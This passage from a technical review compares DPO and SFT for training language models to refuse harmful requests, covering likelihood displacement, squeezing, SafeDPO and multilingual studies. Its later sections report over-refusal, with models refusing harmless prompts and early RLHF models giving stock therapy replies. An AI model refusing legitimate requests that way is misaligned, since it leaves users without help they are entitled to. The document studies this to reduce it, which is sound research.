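Filtering increased refusals the most, although the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. That probability must have moved to other refusals, so the displacement was benign. The SFT term kept the chosen responses likely, as intended, but increased refusals less than filtering did.

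The comparison has weaknesses. The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, too few to fill one batch, so that run involved far less training. Less training could explain why refusals survived, though not why they increased. The gold run also used a learning rate one-fifth of that used in the other runs.

The mixed loss is also sensitive to $\alpha$. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the DPO part pushes the chosen response up with a strength of $\beta$ times a factor below one, and the SFT part adds a push of strength $\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT part is at least ten times stronger. The DPO part also fades as the gap widens, while the SFT part keeps its weight, so training turns into imitation with little to hold the model near the reference model. If $\alpha$ is too small, the original problem remains. Of the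 three values Razin and colleagues tried, 0.1 worked best for Llama and 1 for Gemma, though both models were trained on the same prompts.

### The squeezing effect

Ren proposed a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, which comes from pushing down a response that is already unlikely. (Some papers use "squeezing" and "likelihood displacement" for the same thing, but displacement is the fall itself and squeezing is one possible cause.)

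The derivative of the SFT loss gives the size of each push. Reversing its sign, to make a rejected response $r$ less likely, changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \;\text{ for every other response } i$$

where $p$ is the current probability and $\eta$ the step size. The rejected logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The likeliest response gets the biggest lift, and the softmax then takes probability from the less likely ones to pay for it.

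In this example, a poorly aligned model chooses among four responses to a harmful request. The most likely is a harmful answer in the model's own style. The rejected response in the training pair is a harmful answer by another author, which the model would almost never write. The table shows the probabilities after one step of size one.

| Response | Before | Push down the other author's answer | Push down the model's favourite | Push down the other author's answer and raise the refusal |
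|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite harmful answer | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Vague evasion | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Other author's harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

In the third column, the rejected answer could lose at most 0.01 in probability, but the model's most likely answer, which is also harmful, gained 0.10, mostly from the refusal. A second step would raise that answer to 0.89 and lower the refusal to 0.08. Each step makes the model more harmful even though it lowers the probability of a harmful answer. The same operation makes refusal more likely when the rejected response is the model's most likely answer, which is an argument for sampling rejected responses from the model being trained.

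The last column shows why squeezing alone can't explain displacement. DPO raises the chosen response as well as lowering the rejected one, and when both effects are equally strong and act on the same softmax, the changes to all other logits cancel. The refusal's probability then doubles. Razin and colleagues prove that in Ren's simplified setting, where the hidden embedding stays fixed, the chosen response never loses probability. In their analysis, displacement requires the hidden embedding to change, as in the "No" and "Never" example.

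Real responses fall between the two cases. Once a refusal and a set of instructions have diverged, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding text, so the two pushes cancel less completely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports measurements that look like squeezing. Training Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 11.9 and of the rejected ones by 26.4, while that of the model's most confident output rose by 5.9.

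The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning. *SPS* (2026) describes how penalising low-probability tokens concentrates probability on the tokens that already dominate, even though the model writes its own training responses. Its experiments concern the accuracy of answers to questions, where this concentration makes the model's attempts less varied. On harmful requests, the effect on harmlessness would depend on whether the dominant answer was a refusal.

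### Newer ways to limit the push

Ren's remedy is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO starts. Ren evaluated it by win rates on general dialogue. It would be awkward for refusals, because SFT would teach the model to write harmful answers and DPO would then have to undo that.

Cho and colleagues instead change the loss. They observe that DPO can minimise its loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture, $\lambda \pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which cannot reach zero because the reference model's share is fixed. For training on a single pair, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every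 step. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a chosen refusal that starts at probability 0.4 cannot drop below 0.2, but this guarantee does not extend to other refusals.

*MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the responses to reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the DPO loss but changes the optimiser to avoid directions in which the loss curves sharply. Both methods are meant to reduce squeezing, but the filtering experiment showed that keeping the chosen text likely does not ensure that the model refuses.

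Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push only where they expect it to do damage. For each pair, they compute $s$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the rejected response's tokens, and convert it into a gate:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

The gate multiplies the rejected response's log ratio in the DPO loss. At $s = 0.20$ the gate is 0.99, so training is almost ordinary DPO. At $s = 0.10$ it is 0.5, and at $s = 0.02$ it is about 0.02, which nearly removes the rejected response from the loss. The gap between the chosen log ratio and the gated rejected one also grows more slowly, so the loss keeps training the chosen response for longer.

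They compared this method with DPO and three variants on the same small Pythia model. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, and Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for the reward. The table shows changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

| Method | Chosen minus rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
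| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gating disturbed unrelated responses the least, but Cal-DPO without gating reversed the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood almost as well. Language models acting as judges preferred the gated versions' responses in 52 to 69% of comparisons, though these used only 30 prompts from UltraFeedback.

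Mouiche and Bahi did not test safety and left the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work. This matters because the gate depends on how improbable a response is, not how harmful it is. In a model that already refuses most requests, harmful answers are often the improbable ones, and a developer may want to keep making them less likely. Gating cut the fall in rejected responses from 26.4 to 7.3, which could preserve good writing in ordinary dialogue but also leave harmful answers easier to elicit.

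### When displacement is harmless

Defenders of preference optimisation can accept all these measurements but deny that they show a general danger. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully.

Some displacement is also unavoidable. *MaPPO* recounts an argument by Rafailov and other researchers that rests on the KL divergence. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

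$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which is never positive. Any training that changes the model must, on average, make its old responses less likely, including training that turns every answer into a better refusal. Chosen responses that resemble the model's own samples will therefore tend to lose probability. This helps to explain why the filtered pairs, which the model wrote, lost probability while refusals increased, and why the gold pairs, which other models wrote, did not.

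The amount of displacement also varies widely. Under ordinary DPO on the Anthropic dialogues, Mouiche and Bahi measured a fall of 6.2 in the chosen responses of Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in those of the similarly sized LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses became more likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the chosen one. It concludes that the problem is the unregulated push on these responses, not preference optimisation itself.

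This reply defends the method well, but common practice can still produce the problem. Developers often improve a model that already refuses most harmful requests by training it on pairs of its own responses. Razin and colleagues built their dataset this way, and most of its pairs contained two refusals. Taking the chosen response from a stronger model avoids such pairs, but in the *More is Less* experiments it taught models to recognise a style and left them easier to jailbreak. A safer approach is to sample more responses to each prompt until the model has produced both a refusal and a compliant answer, and to drop the prompts where it never does. Even then, the log-probability of the chosen response doesn't reliably show whether the model will refuse. It fell in the filtered runs while refusals increased, and it rose in Manacá-1B, which kept complying with harmful requests.

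## Comparisons on the same data

The simplest way to test whether learning from rejected responses makes a model safer is to train two copies of it on the same preference pairs. One copy imitates the chosen responses, while the other also learns from the rejected ones, and a judge counts each copy's harmful answers. Researchers have run several similar experiments, but in most of them the second copy starts where the first one finished, so it also gets extra training.

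### What the original DPO experiment measured

Rafailov and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2023, on Anthropic's 170,000 helpful and harmless dialogues. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on the chosen responses and then trained it further with DPO. Each model answered single-turn test prompts, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the chosen responses. DPO improved on the chosen responses, while SFT did not. DPO also matched or beat a compute-intensive alternative in which the SFT model wrote 128 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best.

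But GPT-4 was asked which response was more helpful, and nobody counted harmful answers. For a prompt like the one about the neighbour's email, GPT-4 might have preferred the refusal or the instructions, and the win rates don't show which. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used the same dataset and question with Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answer for 53 of 100 queries and the SFT model's for 16. Both results are good evidence that DPO improves general quality on this data, but not much evidence about harmlessness.

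### Red-teaming in six languages

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) counted harmful answers. They started with an early version of Aya 23, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Native speakers wrote harmful prompts, a language model produced variations on some of them, and two larger models each wrote a response. GPT-4 picked the better response. These pairs made up 15% of the training data, and the rest covered ordinary requests.

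With GPT-4 as the judge, SFT on the chosen responses cut harmful answers by 56.6% relative to the starting model, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. Adding the rejected responses therefore made no useful difference to harmlessness, but it did improve ordinary answers a little. GPT-4 preferred the SFT model's ordinary answers to the starting model's 67.4% of the time, and DPO raised that to 71%. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by DPO gives the best balance, but its advantage over SFT alone is in the ordinary answers.

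Native speakers also rated a sample of the answers. They found 25.6% of the SFT model's answers harmful and 30.5% of the DPO model's, while GPT-4's figures were 11.2% and 14.4%. The native speakers' rates were more than twice GPT-4's, but both rated SFT alone as safer.

The experiment also included a control model, SFT-Random, which imitated a response picked at random from each pair. Imitating the chosen response instead improved safety by 7.4% on the mixed data and by 12.2% on safety data alone. So the labels contained information about harm, and SFT had already used it by imitating the chosen responses. Running DPO on the same labels afterwards brought no further improvement.

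### Pairs with a clear difference in harm

Contrast had a far larger effect in an experiment where one response in each safety pair was plainly harmful. In *Safer-Instruct*, Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) collected hate speech, sexual content, posts about self-harm and tips for illegal acts, and used a model to write an instruction that each text might answer. The text became the rejected response, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen one, usually a refusal. The researchers trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, on 9,000 pairs, half of which were for ordinary requests. For comparison, they trained it on 9,000 of the Anthropic pairs.

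GPT-4 judged 39.6% of the original Alpaca's answers to 900 test prompts safe. SFT on the Anthropic data raised this to 70.9%, and adding DPO gave 71.8%, a difference well within sampling error. On the new data, SFT reached 68.8% and DPO 85.9%.

Shi and colleagues suspect that the Anthropic pairs gave a weak signal because the same model probably wrote both responses, which made them too similar. The new pairs came from very different sources. That explanation fits the displacement results, in which similar pairs did the most damage. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the quality of their chosen responses.

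A large difference between responses can also cause problems. In the *More is Less* experiments, for example, DPO seemed to learn GPT-4o's style. Safer-Instruct may have avoided this by including ordinary requests, for which the chosen response was the original Alpaca answer and the rejected one was GPT-4's response to some harmful prompt, usually a refusal. GPT-4's style therefore appeared in both chosen and rejected responses, so preferring it everywhere would not have lowered the loss.

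This experiment also counts against the view that good demonstrations are enough. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found 99% of the chosen responses appropriate, yet SFT on such responses left nearly a third of the answers unsafe. The test was hard, since GPT-4 itself answered only 59.7% of the Safer-Instruct prompts safely. On those prompts, the student reached 52.0% after imitating GPT-4's filtered refusals through SFT, and 73.0% after DPO, which contrasts preferred responses with rejected ones.

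A smaller test on the Anthropic data also found no gain in harmlessness from DPO. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* compares four versions of OPT-350M on 50 prompts containing the word "kill", "murder" or "rape". A reward model scored the answers, and those scoring −3 or more counted as harmless. The base model gave 21 harmless answers, SFT 24, DPO alone 18, and SFT followed by DPO 22. On 50 ordinary prompts, the number of helpful answers rose from 28 with SFT to 33 with DPO. According to the abstract, the combined model did best on every metric, but SFT alone gave more harmless answers.

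A gap of two answers means little, and the scoring adds doubt. The reward model gave very low scores to empty or irrelevant replies, so some of the "harmful" answers may have been merely useless. Limited hardware also put DPO at a disadvantage, since it updated only a small set of added weights and made one pass through the data, while SFT made two.

### When the labels reward safety

The SafeRLHF dataset, from researchers at Peking University, lets a developer use different labels for the same text. For each pair of responses, one label marks the more helpful response and another marks the safer one. Each response also has a label of safe or unsafe.

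Xu and colleagues combined these into one preference that put safety first. When both responses were safe, they chose the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. They began with Llama-2-7B after SFT on general instructions, which answered 41.6% of test prompts safely. An evaluation model from the SafeRLHF project did the judging. They then ran SFT on the dataset's safe responses, and their main results list an SFT model, probably this one, at 52.1%. DPO on all the pairs raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs of two safe ones raised it to 95.8%, though helpfulness then dropped. (The 95.8% appears in their main results simply as "DPO".)

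These gains are large, and the filtering suggests that they come mainly from pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Such pairs were a minority in the experiment on SORRY-Bench prompts, where DPO lowered refusal rates. But they are not always enough, because Manacá-1B still complied when Menezes and colleagues contrasted refusals with harmful answers.

The SFT baseline may also have been weak. Imitating safe responses raised the safety rate by only about ten points, whereas Bianchi and colleagues made a similar model much safer with a few hundred good refusals. A safe response can still be a poor demonstration. In one SafeRLHF example, a user asks how to abuse a pet unnoticed, and the safe response is rambling advice on coping with frustration. With better demonstrations, DPO might have had less to correct.

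Xu and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. PPO trained the model on its own responses, with rewards learned from the same pairs, and reached 99.6% on the full dataset, compared with 71.8% for DPO. When the researchers instead ran DPO in rounds, sampling new pairs from the model each time and labelling them with a learned reward model, it reached 99.7% in the second round. The benefit of contrast therefore depended heavily on whether the model learned from its own responses.

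### The same responses with different labels

Changing only the preference labels can reverse DPO's effect on harmlessness. In *SafeDPO* (ICLR 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on the SafeRLHF data, then ran DPO with different labels. After SFT alone, the model answered 45.5% of about 800 test prompts harmlessly. DPO lowered this to 37.6% when the more helpful response was labelled as chosen, and raised it to 75.7% when the safer response was.

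A slight bias in the labels is enough for this to happen, because a small $\beta$ magnifies small gaps in reward. If the helpfulness labels favour the unsafe response in 55% of mixed pairs, and nothing else affects the reward, the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 7.4. If they favour the safe response in 55% of pairs instead, the odds of a safe answer increase by the same factor. Training usually stops short of the optimum, but the calculation helps to explain how DPO on general user votes could lower refusal rates without anyone intending it.

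SafeDPO is a version of DPO designed for this problem. Kim and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The ideal model then gives unsafe responses a probability of exactly zero. A judge with this reward always prefers a safe response to an unsafe one, which leads to a simple rule for the data:

- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
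- If only the less helpful response is safe, swap the two.
- If neither is safe, discard the pair.

The method also adds a margin $\Delta$ to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_r) - h_r \Delta\big)$$

Here $h_r$ is one if the rejected response is unsafe and zero if safe. With $\Delta = 2$, a mixed pair starts with a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.69, and the factor multiplying $\beta$ in the gradient starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5. Such pairs therefore produce larger gradients, and for longer. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the ideal model unchanged, though *BSO* (2026), which describes a rival method, calls the margin a heuristic.

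SafeDPO gave harmless answers to 96.9% of the test prompts. The swapped pairs seem to matter a great deal, since ordinary DPO reached only 49.8% when the researchers dropped, rather than swapped, every pair whose more helpful response was unsafe. Those pairs compare a helpful but harmful answer with a safe one, which is the choice a harmful request presents.

The margin may matter more than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call its effect on ordinary DPO modest, but when the safer response was the chosen one, a margin of 10 raised the share of harmless responses from 76.8% to 93.9%. Xu and colleagues' run without pairs in which both responses were unsafe in effect followed the SafeDPO rule with no margin. It reached 80.8%, although the training settings and evaluation model were different.

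*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2025) also combines helpfulness and safety labels. Zhang, Torr and colleagues trained Mistral, an open base model, with DPO. It scored 96.9 out of 100 for harmless answers after training on safety pairs, 62.9 after helpfulness pairs, and 39.7 after both together. Their own method sets a target gap between the two responses in each pair. Up to a constant shift, the more helpful response should lead by 1.5 if only it is safe, lead by 1 if both are safe, tie if neither is, and trail by 0.5 if only the other is safe. Mistral scored 95.2 when trained this way on the combined data. IPO, which aims for the same fixed gap on every pair, scored 89.8, so much of DPO's failure on the combined data came from its loss function.

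*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several more safety variants, including one that trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute overfitting in safety training to models understanding one response in a pair better than the other, and adjust the strength of training on each. Comparing such variants helps a developer decide how to use rejected responses, but doesn't show whether SFT could have done as well without those responses.

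### The results side by side

The helpfulness scales differ between experiments, so the figures in this table are comparable only within a row. "DPO" means DPO after SFT.

| Comparison | Harmlessness: SFT | Harmlessness: DPO | Helpfulness: SFT | Helpfulness: DPO | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | Not measured | Not measured | No better than chosen responses | Better than chosen responses | Judge asked only about helpfulness |
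| Aakanksha and colleagues, Aya 23 8B | Harmful answers down 56.6% | Harmful answers down 54.7% | 67.4% wins | 71% wins | GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the answers |
| Shi and colleagues, Alpaca 7B, Anthropic pairs | 70.9% safe | 71.8% safe | Not measured | 3.0 out of 10 | Similar responses in each pair |
| Shi and colleagues, Alpaca 7B, Safer-Instruct pairs | 68.8% safe | 85.9% safe | Not measured | 4.8 out of 10 | Responses from very different sources |
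| *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, OPT-350M | 48% harmless | 44% harmless | 56% | 66% | 50 prompts for each measure, less training for DPO |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, all pairs | 52.1% safe | 71.8% safe | −2.1 | −1.6 | Possibly weak demonstrations |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, mixed pairs only | 52.1% safe | 95.8% safe | −2.1 | −2.9 | DPO used a filtered dataset |
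| Kim and colleagues, Alpaca 7B, helpfulness labels | 45.5% harmless | 37.6% harmless | 0 | 10 | Labels ignored safety |
| Kim and colleagues, Alpaca 7B, safety labels | 45.5% harmless | 75.7% harmless | 0 | 0.5 | Evaluation model from the project that made the data |

DPO clearly reduced harm when the preference pairs contrasted safe responses with harmful ones, either through their labels or through how they were constructed. It made almost no difference on the Anthropic data or in the Aya experiment, where GPT-4 chose between responses from two capable models and many pairs may not have differed in safety. All the models are small by current standards, and most date from 2023 or earlier.

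### Extra training and different starting points

The natural control for DPO's extra training is extra SFT. Rafailov and colleagues ran this control on summaries of forum posts, starting both SFT on the chosen summaries and DPO from the same fine-tuned model. The extra SFT brought no significant improvement, while DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time. Shi and colleagues ran SFT until the loss stopped improving, so a few more steps probably would not have produced the 17-point gain either.

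Other training settings can also affect safety. *QA-LIGN* (2025) includes a DPO baseline trained for eight times as many steps as its main method, and notes that a smaller batch size may make DPO safer but less helpful on harmless prompts. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best result. Tuning one method more than another could easily produce a lead of a few points.

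DPO's results also depend on whether SFT comes first. In the Aya experiment, DPO without initial SFT on the chosen responses gave 10.1% more harmful answers than DPO with it, and its ordinary answers won only 48% of comparisons with the starting model's. Xu and colleagues found that DPO reached 55.4% safety without SFT on safe responses and 71.8% with it, whereas PPO stayed above 99% either way.

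An example with three possible responses, only two of which appear in the data, illustrates DPO's weakness. The reference model gives each of these two a probability of 0.5 and never writes the third. A model that gives the rejected response a probability of zero, the chosen one 0.1 and the unseen one 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. RLHF rules this out because its KL penalty is infinite if the model gives any probability to a response that the reference model never writes. DPO has more room for this kind of mistake when the preference data look unlike the model's own responses.

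*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also reports that SFT and DPO have different benefits, in this case when training a small add-on that makes an existing model safer. SFT alone produced fluent text with limited safety gains, while DPO alone improved safety but damaged the text. Using both improved safety and kept the text fluent. The researchers took the chosen responses from a safer model and the rejected ones from the model they wanted to fix.

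### What the judge counts as safe or helpful

An evaluation model can favour a method trained on similar judgements. Kim and colleagues tested this with Safe RLHF, which learns separate models of helpfulness and harm and then trains with PPO. Evaluation models nearly identical to those used in its training gave Safe RLHF 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 1.3, while independent models gave Safe RLHF 4.2 and SafeDPO 4.6. Some of PPO's lead in Xu and colleagues' results may have the same cause, since their evaluation models came from the SafeRLHF project and PPO's rewards came from that project's labels.

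Helpfulness is even harder to judge on harmful prompts. GPT-4 gave the SFT model 4.3 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 8.1. Human raters reversed the order, calling 87% of the SFT model's responses helpful but only 50% of SafeDPO's. The researchers had told the raters to count a direct answer to a question about abusing a pet as helpful but harmful. GPT-4 seems to have treated safety as part of helpfulness, which is also common in the SafeRLHF labels.

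This makes the original DPO result harder to interpret. When GPT-4 picked the more helpful answer to a dangerous question, it may have favoured a refusal. The measured preference could therefore partly reflect harmlessness, but the win rate alone doesn't show how much.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Imitation might match preference optimisation on familiar requests and still fall behind on new ones. Safer-Instruct offers some evidence for this, because it also tested the model trained on its pairs on prompts from Anthropic's data and from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 79.7% to 94.7% on Anthropic's prompts and from 74.7% to 90.0% on BeaverTails. The model trained on Anthropic's own pairs reached 86.0% on Anthropic's prompts, less than the DPO model trained on Safer-Instruct's pairs.

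Aakanksha and colleagues also tested transfer between kinds of harm. "Global" harms are those people recognise everywhere, such as advice on suicide, while "local" harms depend on a culture or its history. This table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Safety prompts used in training | Tested on local harms: SFT | Tested on local harms: DPO | Tested on global harms: SFT | Tested on global harms: DPO |
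|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

When the training prompts were all local, DPO led by three points on both local and global harms. Since the lead was just as large on local harms, the kind covered in training, it probably reflects something about the local pairs rather than better generalisation to new prompts. The lead disappeared when the training data included both kinds.

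*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO on prompts that other teams had written. For one team's models, SFT alone won 11% of comparisons and the combination won 9%; in most of the rest, the two responses tied or were both bad. For another team's models, the combination won 40% and SFT alone won 22%. The comparisons measured which response was better, not how often either was harmful.

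The choice of labels mattered on unfamiliar prompts as well as familiar ones. When Kim and colleagues tested their models on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, DPO trained on helpfulness labels responded harmlessly to 14.5% of them, DPO trained on safety labels to 81.5%, and SafeDPO to all of them. However, SafeDPO also refused more harmless prompts than the other methods.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They took a LLaMA-7B model that had undergone SFT on general instructions and trained it with PPO, DPO, ORPO and another preference method. The training data included about 10,800 SafeRLHF pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They tested the models on one familiar and two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its safety judgements agreed with human ones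 98.4% of the time.

PPO and DPO were the safest and lost little safety on unfamiliar prompts. SFT did worse, but the comparison isn't fair because the SFT model had never trained on the safety data. ORPO offers a better comparison because it used the same pairs and starting model as DPO, but its loss is mainly imitation with a mild contrast added. Its safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts, and it ranked lowest of the preference methods. If the imitation term caused this, stronger contrast does help refusals generalise to new requests. Training a model only to imitate the safe response in each of those pairs would test this directly.

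## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

A model that extends its refusals to new requests can also refuse harmless ones, such as a novelist's question about poisons. Preference optimisation might prevent this. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, the Hausa study, concludes that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. Testing that claim requires measuring both how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, as these invented numbers show.

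| Model (invented) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses whenever the wording sounds alarming | 5% | 60% |
| Judges what the user is trying to do | 5% | 4% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% |

A test with only harmful requests could not tell the model that reacts to alarming wording from the one that judges intent.

### What DPO changed in Hausa

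The Hausa study started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. It used 3,000 "gold" examples, which were machine-translated and then corrected by people, and 7,000 "silver" examples, which were machine-translated but left uncorrected. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The last two columns are scores out of 100.

| Training | Harmful prompts answered safely | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
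|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 26 | 2 |
| SFT, gold | 100% | 40.5% | 18 | 24 |
| SFT then DPO, gold | 100% | 11.0% | 26 | 2 |
| SFT, gold and silver | 100% | 24.5% | 26 | 35 |
| SFT then DPO, gold and silver | 100% | 11.0% | 24 | 4 |

On the gold data, DPO cut false refusals from 40.5% to 11% and produced no unsafe answers. The researchers credit the contrast between refusing and complying. They attribute the collapse in fluency to the loss, which rewards a gap between two responses but doesn't reward good Hausa.

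However, the scores after DPO are almost the same as those of the model before any fine-tuning. The published examples are similar too. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model and both DPO models rambled about the shop and didn't refuse. The study reports a 100% refusal rate, but the judge only labelled each answer safe or unsafe, so incoherent text could count as a refusal. The simplest explanation is that DPO undid most of what SFT had taught, good and bad. The results can't show whether DPO itself caused this or something went wrong when the researchers applied it on top of SFT.

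It is also hard to see how DPO could have learned from this training data when to refuse, because all the prompts came from categories of harm and no pair showed the model answering an ordinary question. Adding the silver data cut SFT's false refusals from 40.5% to 24.5%, even though SFT doesn't compare preferred responses with rejected ones.

The false refusal rates may also be too low. The judge labelled each answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and partly helpful answers counted as half. A model that refused only 11% of prompts should therefore score at least 44.5 for helpfulness, but it scored 26. The two columns can't both come from those labels, and the refusal count probably misses many useless answers.

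### Five models in Arabic

A larger study found no consistent effect of DPO. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five chat models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts that people had written in Arabic. They report B, the false refusal rate, and H, the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses.

A low H does not always mean that the model gave harmful answers. Annotators read 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt and found 25 of them harmful. The other 19 were half-refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

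SFT on refusals alone soon produced models that refused everything. After ten training steps, or about 320 examples, Llama's B had risen from 10% to 100%. Mixing in helpful answers to ordinary prompts partly restored the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For each model, Zbib and colleagues picked the mixture with the lowest B among those that kept H at 90% or more, and then ran DPO.

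| Model | B: before | B: SFT | B: SFT then DPO | H: before | H: SFT | H: SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 8.3% | 18.6% | 13.7% | 69.9% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5% | 22.6% | 17.9% | 71.1% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% | 16.5% | 16.3% | 86.2% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama 8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 31.3% | 79.6% | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% | 14.0% | 29.7% (estimate) | 74.7% | 90.0% | 97.5% (estimate) |

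DPO made the two Qwen models more willing to answer both kinds of prompt and Llama less willing. ALLaM lost four points of H and gained almost nothing in B. The Fanar figures after DPO are estimates, because the researchers could not run a comparable test. They took Fanar's result from another version of DPO and added the median difference between the two versions in the other models. Fanar's measured result under that other version also showed B roughly doubling, to 30.1%.

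One version trained the model to prefer the better of two helpful answers to each harmless prompt. The other, shown in the table, trained it to prefer a helpful answer over a refusal. In matched runs on the four measured models, the results differed by at most three points, and Llama refused more harmless prompts with the second version, even though that version should reduce false refusals.

SFT alone also produced some of these shifts. When trained on one refusal for every nine helpful answers, Llama reached 31.2% and 95.3%, close to its results after DPO. The Qwen results are better evidence for DPO, because no SFT mixture the researchers tried kept H above 85% with so few false refusals. However, they tried only a few mixtures, none with less than 5% refusals.

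The measurements are also noisy. The judge model agreed with human labels on 88.7% of a sample, and two DPO runs on Llama that used the same data in different orders had false refusal rates of 29% and 75%.

### Stock replies from too much harmlessness training

Preference optimisation can therefore cause false refusals as well as fix them, and RLHF caused them in one of its earliest uses. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, the model would recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

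"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes excessive refusals to over-optimising for harmlessness and under-optimising for helpfulness. During training, the model's harmlessness scores rose to the very top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary part of their range. A bare refusal was enough to score highly on harmlessness, and that score did not penalise the model for refusing too often.

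Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF partly solved the problem of refusing harmless requests. Like adding helpful answers for SFT in Arabic, this changed the training data but not the objective.

### Pairs that mark the boundary

A single preference pair can't teach a model when to refuse, because that requires telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer can teach the difference by matching each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and reversing the preference. In the email example, the developer prefers the refusal when the account is the neighbour's and the instructions when it is the user's own.

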